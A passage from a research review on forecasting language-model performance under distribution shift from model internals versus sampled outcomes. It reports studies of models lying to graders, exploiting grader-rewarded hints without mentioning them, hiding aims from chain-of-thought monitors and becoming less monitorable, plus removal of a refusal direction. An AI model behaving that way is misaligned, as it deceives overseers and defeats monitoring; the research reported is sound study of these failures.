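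Both theorems concern the information in an agent's behaviour, however the agent produces it. A gigantic table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the conditions of the 2025 theorem. A researcher could extract the probabilities from the table, although it calculates nothing. Richens and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

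These theorems are also hard to use for forecasting success, because they assume that the agent already succeeds across a wide range of shifts or goals. They are more useful for forecasting failure. If a researcher knows the true probabilities, and the probabilities extracted from an agent differ from them by more than the bound allows, the agent must exceed the assumed failure rate on at least one goal of that length.

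### Process evidence or well-aimed sampling

Someone who thinks outcomes are enough can cite most of these experiments as support. McCoy and colleagues counted right and wrong answers, and Vafa and colleagues counted valid routes, both of which are outcomes. As with the X-rays without chest tubes, the researchers used an idea about the process to choose which inputs to test, but the results would have been equally good evidence if they had chosen the same inputs by accident.

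The inferred process adds something beyond the test results only if it predicts results on untested kinds of input. On HANS, a forecaster who saw BERT score 0% on swapped sentences might have concluded that it used the overlap shortcut, and so predicted 0% on sentences with people joined by "and" as well. BERT actually scored 39% on those, and testing a small sample of them would have given a better forecast than the shortcut rule did.

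The o3 experiments are a more successful case. Højmark and colleagues used the results on harmless matters, such as quotation marks, to predict that the later copy's honesty would also depend more on what it believed the grader wanted. The broken promises confirmed this, as did a separate test in which the model could falsify reports. The researchers could get from quotation marks to lying only because they had a hypothesis about why the model behaved as it did. The hypothesis let them predict which copy would change more but not by how much, so they still had to count the broken promises to get the 87% and the 9%.

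## Forecasting from a model's internals

Most of the forecasts so far have relied on models' answers. Researchers can also use activations, the numbers a network computes as it turns an input into an answer. If activations show how a model is handling a new input, they might show that it is likely to be wrong before anyone marks its answer. But studying activations requires expertise and access to the network that marking a few answers does not, so it is worth doing only if it gives better forecasts than a few marked answers would, or works where marked answers are unavailable.

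### Competing with ten labelled examples

*Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal and colleagues, 2023) made an early comparison of this kind. It considers a developer with several language models that score similarly on familiar data. The developer has labelled ten examples of a new kind and wants to know which models will do best on the rest of the new data. The simplest method is to count how many of the ten each model gets right.

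The alternative used feature attributions, which estimate how much each word of an input contributed to a model's answer. The researchers guessed which shortcut might cause errors, then measured how much weight each model gave to the words involved. For the HANS sentence pairs, for example, these were the words that appear in both sentences. They ranked a model lower the more it seemed to use the shortcut. This method requires the ten new inputs but not their labels.

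The table shows how often each method put two models in the right order.

| New data | Right answers on ten examples | Models' confidence | Best attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS, pairs of questions with words swapped | 89% | 9% | 91% |
| HANS, subsequence shortcut | 91% | 40% | 91% |
| HANS, constituent shortcut | 82% | 53% | 87% |

Attributions did slightly better, but only with the right score. The other scores the researchers tried were correct 50% to 76% of the time, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which one to trust.

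These models shared a design and differed mainly in how much of the new data they had seen in training. When the designs differed, an attribution score often ranked a pair of models the same way regardless of which ten examples it used, but the ranking could be wrong. On PAWS, one score ranked two pairs correctly at least 99% of the time and never ranked two other pairs correctly.

Attributions were most useful for ranking models with nearly equal accuracy. In an artificial task, one model was 95% accurate on the new data and another 98%. An attribution score always ranked them correctly, while accuracy on ten labelled examples did so 58% of the time. If the models' errors were independent, ranking them correctly 95% of the time would take about 200 labelled examples. Still, Singhal and colleagues concluded that accuracy on a few examples was a surprisingly strong baseline, especially for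 a developer who doesn't know much about the shift.

### Finding a causal variable by swapping activations

Attributions show which words matter to a model but not what it computes from them. Huang and colleagues tested whether knowing more about the computation improves forecasts. They started with an algorithm that earlier researchers had proposed for a task and looked for its causal variables inside the model. A causal variable is an intermediate quantity, such as the carry in Adder A, whose change alters the answer as the algorithm specifies.

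One task is to find the name that appears only once in a sentence. Given "Then, Alice and Bob were working at the school. Alice decided to give a book to", the model should answer "Bob". The proposed algorithm first computes the causal variable, which is whether the unrepeated name came first or second, and then copies the name from that position.

To find where the model represents it, a researcher can do the following:

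1. Run the model on another sentence in which the answer is the first name, such as one where Carol and Dan are working and Dan gives something to Carol.
2. Copy part of the activations from that run into the same place in the run on Alice and Bob.
3. See whether the answer changes from Bob to Alice. If it changes to Carol, the copied part contains the name itself and not its position.
4. Repeat this with thousands of pairs of sentences, adjusting which part to copy until the answers change as predicted as often as possible.

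The part can be a pattern spread over many units, so copying single units may not be enough. For this task, the best place was in layers 9 to 12, at the second occurrence of the repeated name.

### Using the variable to forecast a new answer

Suppose the same model gets a sentence with Chinese names, in which Li Bai and Du Fu are working and Du Fu decides to give someone a book. The model answers "Li Bai", the name that appears first, and the forecaster wants to know whether to trust that answer.

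Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, copies the position from this run into many English sentences that the model is known to get right. If the model represented "first" in the usual way, it should then give the name that comes first in each sentence, even where the correct answer is the second. If it does this in 19 of 20 sentences, the Chinese answer scores 0.95. A score near 0.5 would suggest that the model hadn't computed a clear position, or had reached its answer in some other way.

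This needs no label because the expected position comes from the model's own answer. But a model that clearly represents the wrong position would also score high, so the forecast relies on wrong answers usually coming with unclear representations. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) makes the same assumption when it applies these methods to models that judge whether programs are correct. It treats an internal state that clearly reads as yes or no as a sign that the verdict is probably right.

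Huang and colleagues also allow a researcher to infer the position from the new sentence. Doing so would expose a clear but wrong position. In such a simple task, though, inferring the position amounts to knowing the right answer.

### Results under ten shifts

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on five tasks. It had to find the unrepeated name, judge whether a price lay between two bounds, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and follow an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. Each task had two shifts that changed the wording or format but not the method for solving it.

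Counterfactual simulation gave the best forecasts under eight of the ten shifts. Its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. For six of the shifts, the table compares it with the model's confidence and with a probe. The probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from the model's activations whether an answer will be right.

| Task | Shift | Model's accuracy | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, probe | AUROC, simulation |
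|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepeated name | English names become Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Price between bounds | Dollar sign becomes a lira sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| City's country | Prompt changes language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| MMLU | An extra option wrongly says that A is correct | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | Passages become longer | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
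| Harry Potter | Request is reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The confidence figures are the best of four versions for each shift. This makes confidence look like a better predictor than it would be in practice, since a forecaster would have to pick a version beforehand.

The probe had done much better on familiar inputs, with an AUROC of 0.955 for prices and 0.822 for names. When the researchers reworded the name task as a question about a story, the AUROC fell to 0.444, worse than guessing. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) suggests that the old probe fails because it relies on a relationship between activations and correctness that has changed. The paper finds that new probes trained on the shifted data can still work well, so the activations still contain information about correctness.

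Huang and colleagues searched the network for other features that predicted correctness. They found many that did so on familiar inputs but very few that still did after a shift, and those few were in places that affected the model's answers. This is good evidence that causal knowledge can help a forecaster choose features that will still predict correctness after a shift.

The advantage also depended on the size of the shift. In one version of the city task, the prompt gave two examples from a single country before asking about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly fell, and confidence and simulation both had an AUROC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Confidence then had an AUROC of at most 0.74, while simulation stayed at 0.93.

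On MMLU, simulation had little or no advantage over confidence. It scored slightly lower on familiar questions (0.785 against 0.810) and only 0.04 higher when the extra option was present. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions cover subjects as different as law and algebra, which share only their multiple-choice format. They used the position of the chosen option as the causal variable. That variable may show whether the model can select the option it has settled on, but not whether it knows the subject.

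These results have some limits as forecasts. The researchers chose shifts that lowered accuracy and excluded up to a tenth of the answers as invalid. They also tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, although wrong answers are much rarer in most of these tasks.

On the lira prompts, 9% of answers were wrong. A forecaster with an AUROC of 0.86 might catch 78% of the wrong answers and also flag 22% of the right ones. It would flag about 27 of every 100 answers, and only 7 of those would be wrong. But 97% of the unflagged answers would be right, compared with 91% overall, which could be useful to someone who can check a quarter of the answers by hand.

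### Shared units without a known algorithm

Some forecasts from internals don't require knowing the model's algorithm. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open language models on addition and subtraction problems written in numerals or words. Median accuracy was 87% with numerals, 36% with English words, 18% with Spanish and 7% with Italian.

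For each model, the researchers found the 1% of units that contributed most to its choice of answer when the problem was written in numerals. Such a set of units is called a circuit. The researchers then measured how much the model relied on the same circuit when the problem was written in words.

Models that used more of the same units for English words were more accurate on them (a correlation of 0.75 across the 13 models). The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and not clearly different from zero in Italian.

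The circuit also helped forecast individual answers. When a model barely used its numeral units, it almost always got the problem wrong. When it used them, it was more likely to succeed but could still fail for some other reason. De Varda and colleagues therefore conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success.

They compared this with a simple measure of uncertainty, the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first piece of its answer. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the table shows how much of the variation in correctness they attributed to each measure when they used both with three other predictors.

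| Language of the problem | Numeral circuit | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

The circuit added some information in every language, but entropy is the better choice if only one can be used. It is also easier to calculate.

This method still relies on an assumption about the process, that a model which is good with numerals should use the same units for words. The researchers found that the choice of problems matters, because a circuit located using numeral problems the model got wrong had almost no power to predict its success with words. They don't know what the units compute, so their forecasts are evidence that internals can help, but not that the forecaster needs to know the steps a model uses to add.

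Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found a related pattern in a small model, Gemma-2-2B. When the model added two numbers, the importance of its components depended on which number had more digits. Swapping the numbers sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although the sum stays the same.

### Forecasting before seeing any new inputs

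All the methods described so far in this section need at least a few of the new inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast how models would treat a new kind of input by inspecting the models only on familiar inputs. The paper's 2026 revision added a test on unseen models.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every acceptable training string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, as in (()). The unacceptable strings had unequal numbers, as in (())). A model could therefore classify every training string correctly either by counting brackets or by checking their nesting.

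The new strings all had equal numbers of brackets but bad nesting. All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they treated the new ones very differently. Many clustered around one of three rules:

| Rule |)( | ))(( | Share of new strings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Accept | Accept | 0% |
| Nesting | Reject | Reject | 100% |
| First symbol | Accept | Reject | About 55% |

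The first-symbol rule accepts any string that begins with an opening bracket. Li and colleagues hadn't expected it, because it gets only about three quarters of familiar strings right. But 18 models used it on the new strings. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. The researchers suspect that the models learned the rule early in training and later learned to override it only on familiar strings.

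To forecast the rule, Li and colleagues examined the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much it draws on each earlier piece of the input. They looked for heads that distinguished the positions where a string breaks the nesting rule because it has had more closing than opening brackets up to that point, as at the third bracket of `())(`. A head qualified if it gave these positions consistently more attention than the others, or consistently less, on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

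A model that only counts brackets has no obvious use for this distinction, so the researchers expected models with such a head to follow the nesting rule. Among two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% rejected most of the new strings. But about a third of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no such head, so its absence was a less reliable sign.

They then tested how well this picked out the nesting group among models that had played no part in fitting the predictor.

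| Evidence | AUROC, training settings already seen | AUROC, new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Has a head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the amount of weight decay. If similar models had already been tested on the new strings, these settings gave the best forecast without anyone looking inside the new model. For a model with an unseen combination of layers and weight decay, forecasts from the settings were barely better than guessing, and the internal evidence was much more useful.

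The general statistics included how much attention went to the end of a string. They weren't based on nesting, yet they predicted the rule at least as well as the heads that Li and colleagues had chosen for their meaning. A forecaster could use them without understanding why they relate to the rule, but would first have to learn the relationship from other models' results on the new strings.

### Forming questions in English

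Li and colleagues repeated the test with 79 larger transformers that had learned to turn statements into questions. Given "The cat does chase the birds that do sing", a model should write "Does the cat chase the birds that do sing?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules fitted all the training sentences.

The rules produce different questions from "The cat that doesn't sleep does chase the birds". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't the cat that sleep does chase the birds?", while moving the main-clause auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does the cat that doesn't sleep chase the birds?"

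On familiar sentences, 59 of the 79 models had an early attention head that usually gave substantial attention to the main auxiliary. Models with such a head tended to do better on the new sentences, and its presence predicted which rule unseen models followed with an AUROC of 0.76. The models differed essentially only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, so their settings couldn't have revealed the rule. Internal evidence was therefore more useful here than for the bracket models with familiar settings, although the forecast was weaker.

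### A good sign need not be a cause

Researchers often use ablation to test an explanation of a network's internals. If an attention head implements the nesting rule, disabling it should make the model follow the rule less. Li and colleagues disabled every head in the bracket models by making it spread its attention evenly.

They found two main types of nesting head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the positions that break the rule. Sign-matching heads attend more to those positions only if the last position breaks the rule, and otherwise attend more to the positions that don't break it. Both types were more common in models that followed the nesting rule on new strings.

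Disabling attention made models with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less, as expected, but made models with sign-matching heads follow it more. Disabling one head at a time had similar but weaker effects. So a sign-matching head can indicate that a model follows the nesting rule even though the head itself interferes with following it.

This result applies only to heads that the researchers classified by their behaviour on the new strings, which a forecaster wouldn't yet have. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, disabling attention tended to reduce nesting for both types. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can be associated with a rule while working against it, but not that the heads used for the forecast generally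 worked against the rule.

In the question-forming models, disabling the relevant heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. Those heads predict the rule but show no clear sign of causing or suppressing it. Other parts of the network may be able to do the same work, so this doesn't prove that the heads have no role.

Causal tests on familiar inputs can also be misleading. Disabling attention in the bracket models lowered their accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had a large effect on new strings. The two effects had a correlation of 0.24.

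Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers strongly affected a model's answer but were poor predictors of whether it would be right. They think the model computes these activations correctly even when its answer is wrong. When a model adds two numbers, for example, changing the digits it has read will change its answer, but knowing that it read them correctly doesn't show whether it will carry correctly.

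This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that causal features were the most robust under shift, because they compared different answers from one model, while Li and colleagues compared different models. A forecaster can use an intermediate step in a computation to judge whether a particular answer is reliable, or a side effect of training to judge which rule a model has learned. Either way, the forecaster needs evidence that the feature predicts results, which a causal test alone can't provide.

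### Whether a few tests would have been enough

The bracket experiment only weakly supports the claim that predicting a model's performance requires knowing its solution process. If every model followed one of the three rules exactly, researchers could identify a model's rule from its answers to two strings, without examining its attention heads. Its answer to `)(` would show whether it used the nesting rule, and its answer to `))((` would distinguish counting from the first-symbol rule.

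The models weren't that consistent, and only three of the 270 rejected every new string. But a slightly larger test would still work well. A model that rejects 80% of the new strings will reject at least six out of ten random ones about 97% of the time. Testing ten strings is much easier than finding a pattern of attention and checking it in hundreds of models. Li and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept, and they used results on the new strings to check their forecasts.

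Huang and colleagues' method worked best on tasks where they knew the model's algorithm, such as those with names and prices, but a simple program can supply the right answers to those tasks. Someone who wanted to know the model's accuracy on prices in lira could therefore mark thousands of answers automatically. Right answers are harder to get for the exam questions in MMLU, and there the method had little advantage. The most promising case is the task of retrieving a city's country, which falls between these two. The researchers only partly understood how the model does this, but simulation still did much better than confidence when the examples in the prompt came from Suriname.

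### When internal evidence is still better

Outcome sampling can show that 91% of a model's answers are right without showing which ones. Someone deciding whether to accept a particular answer needs more than the average. The demand-based assessors described earlier forecast whether a single answer will be right, but they use only the question. Counterfactual simulation uses how the model processed that question, so it could give different forecasts for two questions with the same demands.

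Forecasting from a model's internals is most useful when nobody can check the answer in time and the model's confidence is unreliable. It requires many extra runs for every answer and access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide. A forecaster should first test whether confidence or entropy would do nearly as well, as they did in several of these experiments.

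Internals can also be useful when the new inputs don't exist yet. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranked 48 image classifiers without using any images from the new source. They extracted a circuit for each class of object in each of several familiar styles, then calculated

score = (average similarity of circuits for the same class) − (average similarity of circuits for different classes).

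A model scores high if it recognises dogs in much the same way in photos and paintings, but in a different way from horses. If the average similarity is 0.8 between its circuits for the same class and 0.3 between those for different classes, its score is 0.5.

On PACS, a collection of pictures in four styles, the researchers used three styles to calculate the score and the fourth to test the forecast. The score's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.88 with their accuracy on the fourth style. The correlation was 0.73 when accuracy on the familiar styles was used as the forecast, and 0.72 for the agreement method, which also needs unlabelled images in the new style. The circuit score also did better than both on two larger collections. But when the researchers used only one familiar style to calculate it, its correlations with accuracy fell to between about 0.4 and 0.5.

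Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ranking becomes correct as the number of sampled styles grows, but the proof assumes that more accurate models have higher average scores. They support this assumption with experiments and prove only a related result for models with perfect accuracy.

The training settings may explain some of the success. The 48 models differed in design and training method, and models with the same training method tended to have similar scores and accuracy. In the bracket experiment, settings alone gave the best forecasts when the settings were familiar, but Banerjee and colleagues didn't include a forecast based on settings in their comparison. PACS is also part of DomainBed, and the audit described earlier found that most of the datasets it examined from DomainBed and WILDS were poor tests of whether models rely on shortcuts. A stronger test would use models that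 differ only in their random seeds and a new style in which a familiar shortcut stops working.

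## When an account of the process fails on new inputs

Researchers work out how a model solves a task by studying the model on a sample of inputs. Anyone who uses their account to predict performance on other inputs is extrapolating, as is anyone who predicts it from an earlier test score. This is the main objection to evidence about process, and it applies even when the account is correct for every input studied.

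Another invented adding machine has eight slots for storing carries, one for each column. A researcher tests it on sums of up to eight digits, finds that disabling a slot breaks exactly the sums that need that carry, and concludes that the machine adds by carrying. But a nine-digit sum can need a ninth carry, and the machine has no slot for it. The researcher's conclusion was no better than a perfect score on shorter sums for predicting performance on nine-digit ones. If the researcher had also counted the slots, they could have predicted the failure without testing any nine-digit sums.

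In real networks, parts can change what they do on new inputs, as some attention heads did in the bracket experiment. The tools researchers use to describe those parts can also stop working properly.

### Features that depend on the data

One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). At each point in a text, each layer of a language model produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and most of them mean little on their own. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of items from a large dictionary:

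activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ + b

Each d is a feature, a fixed pattern of activity, and its z is how strongly that feature is present. The term b is the same for every input. Researchers train the SAE to reconstruct the activations accurately while keeping almost all the z's at zero. They then read the passages where a feature is strongest and give it a label, such as "harmful request".

An SAE learns its features from a model's activations on a collection of text, so a concept that is rare in that text may not get a feature. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They looked for its "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations after harmful instructions and after harmless ones. Removing this direction makes a model refuse less.

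One sparse autoencoder (SAE) was trained on web text and another on chatbot conversations, each with 32,768 features. The table shows how much of the variation in the model's activations each SAE reconstructed.

| SAE trained on | Tested on conversations | Tested on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81% | 74% |
| Web text | 75% | 81% |

Each SAE did only five to seven points worse on the other kind of text, but the web-text SAE mostly missed the refusal direction. Even 32 of its features together reconstructed the direction no better than a single feature of the conversation SAE did. The web-text SAE's closest feature responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they occurred, and removing it was less effective at stopping refusals. Someone who had only the web-text SAE might have concluded that the model had no simple mechanism for refusing.

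Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in web text to get their own feature among the 32,768. Their results are preliminary and come from one small model, with one SAE for each kind of text. Random starting weights also affect which features an SAE learns. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, but with different starting weights, shared only about 30% of their features.

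A feature with the right label may also be unreliable on new inputs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looks for features in Gemma 2 models that indicate whether a question can be answered. These features performed inconsistently in new domains and did worse than simple probes in familiar ones.

### How explanations get worse under shift

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for such failures. A model's activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions. A dictionary learned from familiar inputs covers the directions along which activations vary for those inputs, but activations for new inputs may vary along others.

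In the simplest case, the dictionary covers a single line, and the activations for new inputs all lie along another line at an angle θ to it. The dictionary then loses sin²θ of their squared length, which is 3% at 10 degrees, 25% at 30 degrees and 50% at 45 degrees.

For the general case, Lim and colleagues define a "faithfulness gap", the distance between the directions the dictionary covers and those the new inputs mainly use. They prove that the avoidable loss lies between two multiples of the squared gap. In a small artificial network, the gap and the reconstruction error both grew as the researchers made the inputs less familiar.

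They also propose a repair that rotates the dictionary towards the directions the new inputs use, then refits it, leaving the strength of each feature unchanged. This takes seconds and needs about 2,048 unlabelled activations from the new inputs.

The next table gives results for SAEs on prompts designed to make models state falsehoods. Lim and colleagues replaced each model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much this changed the model's error in predicting text, so a perfect reconstruction would score zero.

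| Model | Original dictionary | Repaired dictionary | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.0406 | 0.0017 | 96% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0252 | 0.0163 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0652 | 0.0602 | 8% |

The repair helped least in the largest model. The comparison includes no familiar inputs, so it doesn't show how much of the original error came from the shift.

The geometry can't be the whole explanation either. In a test on GPT-2 with a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE, rotating the dictionary without refitting it closed the gap completely. But removing the features ranked most important in the rotated dictionary had less effect on the model's output than the same test had before the rotation (0.44 against 0.74). Both rotating and refitting the dictionary raised the effect to 0.96, but some of the gap remained.

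An outdated dictionary can reverse the meaning of an explanation. In one case, GPT-2 was about to write "American", and Lim and colleagues calculated how much three active features favoured nationalities over other words. The original dictionary gave −0.55, as if the features were pushing the model away from nationalities. The repaired dictionary gave +1.39 for the same features at the same strengths.

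A forecaster needs some of the new inputs to make this repair, and once they have them, it may be simpler to grade the model's answers to those inputs.

Some researchers think a separate dictionary is unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are already understandable. He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of the units have one main function. If he is right, researchers could avoid the errors that come from training a dictionary on the wrong text.

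They would still have to label the neurons using inputs they had seen. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who labelled it from text without that phrase would mispredict when it activates. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire that an original motive for this research was to anticipate problems before anyone observed them. Labels that predict neurons' activity on familiar text may not be good enough for that.

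### Arithmetic with a bag of heuristics

Even an accurate account may be of little use to a forecaster if it is too complicated. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in four language models that had no special training for it. They concluded that the models combine many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than following a general algorithm or recalling memorised answers.

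The paper's running example is 226 − 68. One neuron in Llama3-8B is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. If a second neuron favoured answers between 140 and 160 and a third favoured answers ending in 8, each rule would allow many answers, but only 158 would satisfy all three.

To find the heuristics, Nikankin and colleagues did the following:

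1. Swap activations between arithmetic problems to find which parts of the model affect the answer.
2. In each of the later layers, keep the 200 neurons with the greatest effect, about 1.5% of the total.
3. Record which problems activate each neuron, and match it to a heuristic if more than 60% of those problems fit.
4. Disable the neurons for one heuristic, and compare the fall in accuracy on problems it covers with the fall on other problems.

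For each of the four operations, they matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one heuristic.

They also report that the parts they identified account for 96% of the model's performance, but that figure doesn't show how accurate the model would be. They kept those parts working, fixed everything else at its average, and divided the right answer's score by the highest score of any answer. After some rescaling, the average result was 0.96. Since a model normally gives the answer with the highest score, a result below 1 means it would get that problem wrong. An average of 0.96 could therefore mean 90% accuracy, if 90% of problems had a result of 1 and the rest 0.6, or zero accuracy, if every problem had a result of 0.96.

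A more serious limit for a forecaster is that Nikankin and colleagues identified these parts, and calculated the 96%, using only problems that the models got right. That makes sense for studying how the models succeed, but the figure is little evidence about where they fail. The problems also used small numbers. Llama3-8B treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token and splits longer ones into several, so a rule about answers between 150 and 180 is of little use for predicting how it handles ten-digit sums.

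Within the range studied, testing the model would be easier than forecasting its accuracy from the heuristics. There are 501,501 additions of two whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000, and running the model on all of them would give its exact accuracy. Forecasting from the heuristics would require combining the effects of thousands of neurons on every possible answer, which amounts to running a rough copy of the model.

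Adder B's rule, by contrast, can be stated in one sentence, and a forecaster can use it to work out B's accuracy at every length. A forecaster might still be able to make some simpler predictions from a bag of heuristics. If few neurons distinguished among answers between 700 and 800, the forecaster could expect more errors there and test those sums first. If no part of the bag passes a carry from column to column, the forecaster has no good reason to expect success on much longer numbers.

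Later studies give simpler descriptions. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, like the hands of a clock, and add them by combining rotations. Nikankin and colleagues had studied two of the same models. Both accounts could be right, since the rules about ranges and last digits may be how the rotations appear when neurons are examined one at a time.

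Also in 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The last-digit features were also active in quite different contexts, such as predicting the year a journal volume came out. So an account based on one kind of input sometimes holds for another. This fits De Varda and colleagues' finding that models that reused their numeral circuit did better on sums in English words.

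### Written reasoning as evidence

When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens, but they had traced a different process. A model's explanation after the fact may simply be the kind that people usually give.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer may be better evidence, because the model can use it to produce the answer. Suppose a model writes out every column and carry of a long addition and gets 99.9% of the columns right. If its answers depend on these written steps, and the error rate per column stays the same in longer sums, it should get 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, of hundred-digit sums right.

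A forecaster could instead extrapolate from scores on shorter sums, as with Adder B, but here the written columns give a reason to expect the extrapolation to work. The forecaster can also change a written carry and see whether the answer changes to match. If it doesn't, the model is getting its answer some other way.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning mentions what determined its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The rates were lower on the harder of two question sets, so written reasoning may become less informative when a model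 moves to harder tasks.

Another experiment trained a model in environments where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that the grader rewarded. The model learned to use the hint on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six environments, its reasoning mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time. Someone who took the reasoning at face value would expect the model to do just as well without the hint.

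These experiments measured whether the reasoning revealed a known influence, but not whether reading that reasoning improves forecasts of success on new inputs. Researchers could test this by giving one group of forecasters a model's old answers and another group the same answers with the reasoning, then comparing the accuracy of their forecasts.

Written reasoning is probably more reliable when the model can't do the task without it. A model can easily follow a hint without mentioning it, but may not be able to add two 100-digit numbers without writing out the steps. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning, models had difficulty hiding their aims from a monitor that read it.

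But newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable (less useful for catching problems) than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So a forecaster who has confirmed that one model depends on its written steps shouldn't assume that its successor does too.

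### What an account would need to support a forecast

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, accept much of the objection. They argue that explanations of a model's internals could evaluate it better than scores alone if they met scientific standards. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could show it to be wrong. It should be reproducible, which for them includes holding on inputs unlike the original ones. It should also be predictive, meaning that it implies what the model will do in untested conditions.

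The main example is a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in all the sentences researchers have studied, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. They find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. It could be detecting doctors or detecting men. More sentences like these would not show which, but a sentence about a female doctor would, because the two explanations predict different translations.

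Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common kinds of method yet meets all three standards.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks, which make a model use concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Li and colleagues used attention patterns on familiar inputs to predict which rule unseen models would follow on new ones, and their predictions were clearly better than chance. In the refusal study, Kissane and colleagues found that an SAE trained on web text missed a concept that one trained on conversations captured. Lee and colleagues instead cite the study as a case where a feature found with chat data failed on web text.

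These standards still make tests on new inputs decisive, as a defender of outcome sampling could object, but the tests can be much smaller than those outcome sampling needs. If a few sentences about female doctors and male nurses show that the neuron detects doctors, a forecaster can predict the translation of many other sentences about doctors. The forecaster must still assume that the neuron has the same function in those sentences.

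Neighbourhood invariance, one of the methods that Lee and colleagues consider promising for forecasting, needs no account of the process. It measures how consistently a model classifies slightly altered versions of the same input. Lee and colleagues report that it remained reliable under shifts where other methods failed.

### The value of a partial account

A forecaster may need to understand only the part of a process that a shift affects. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-option test. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

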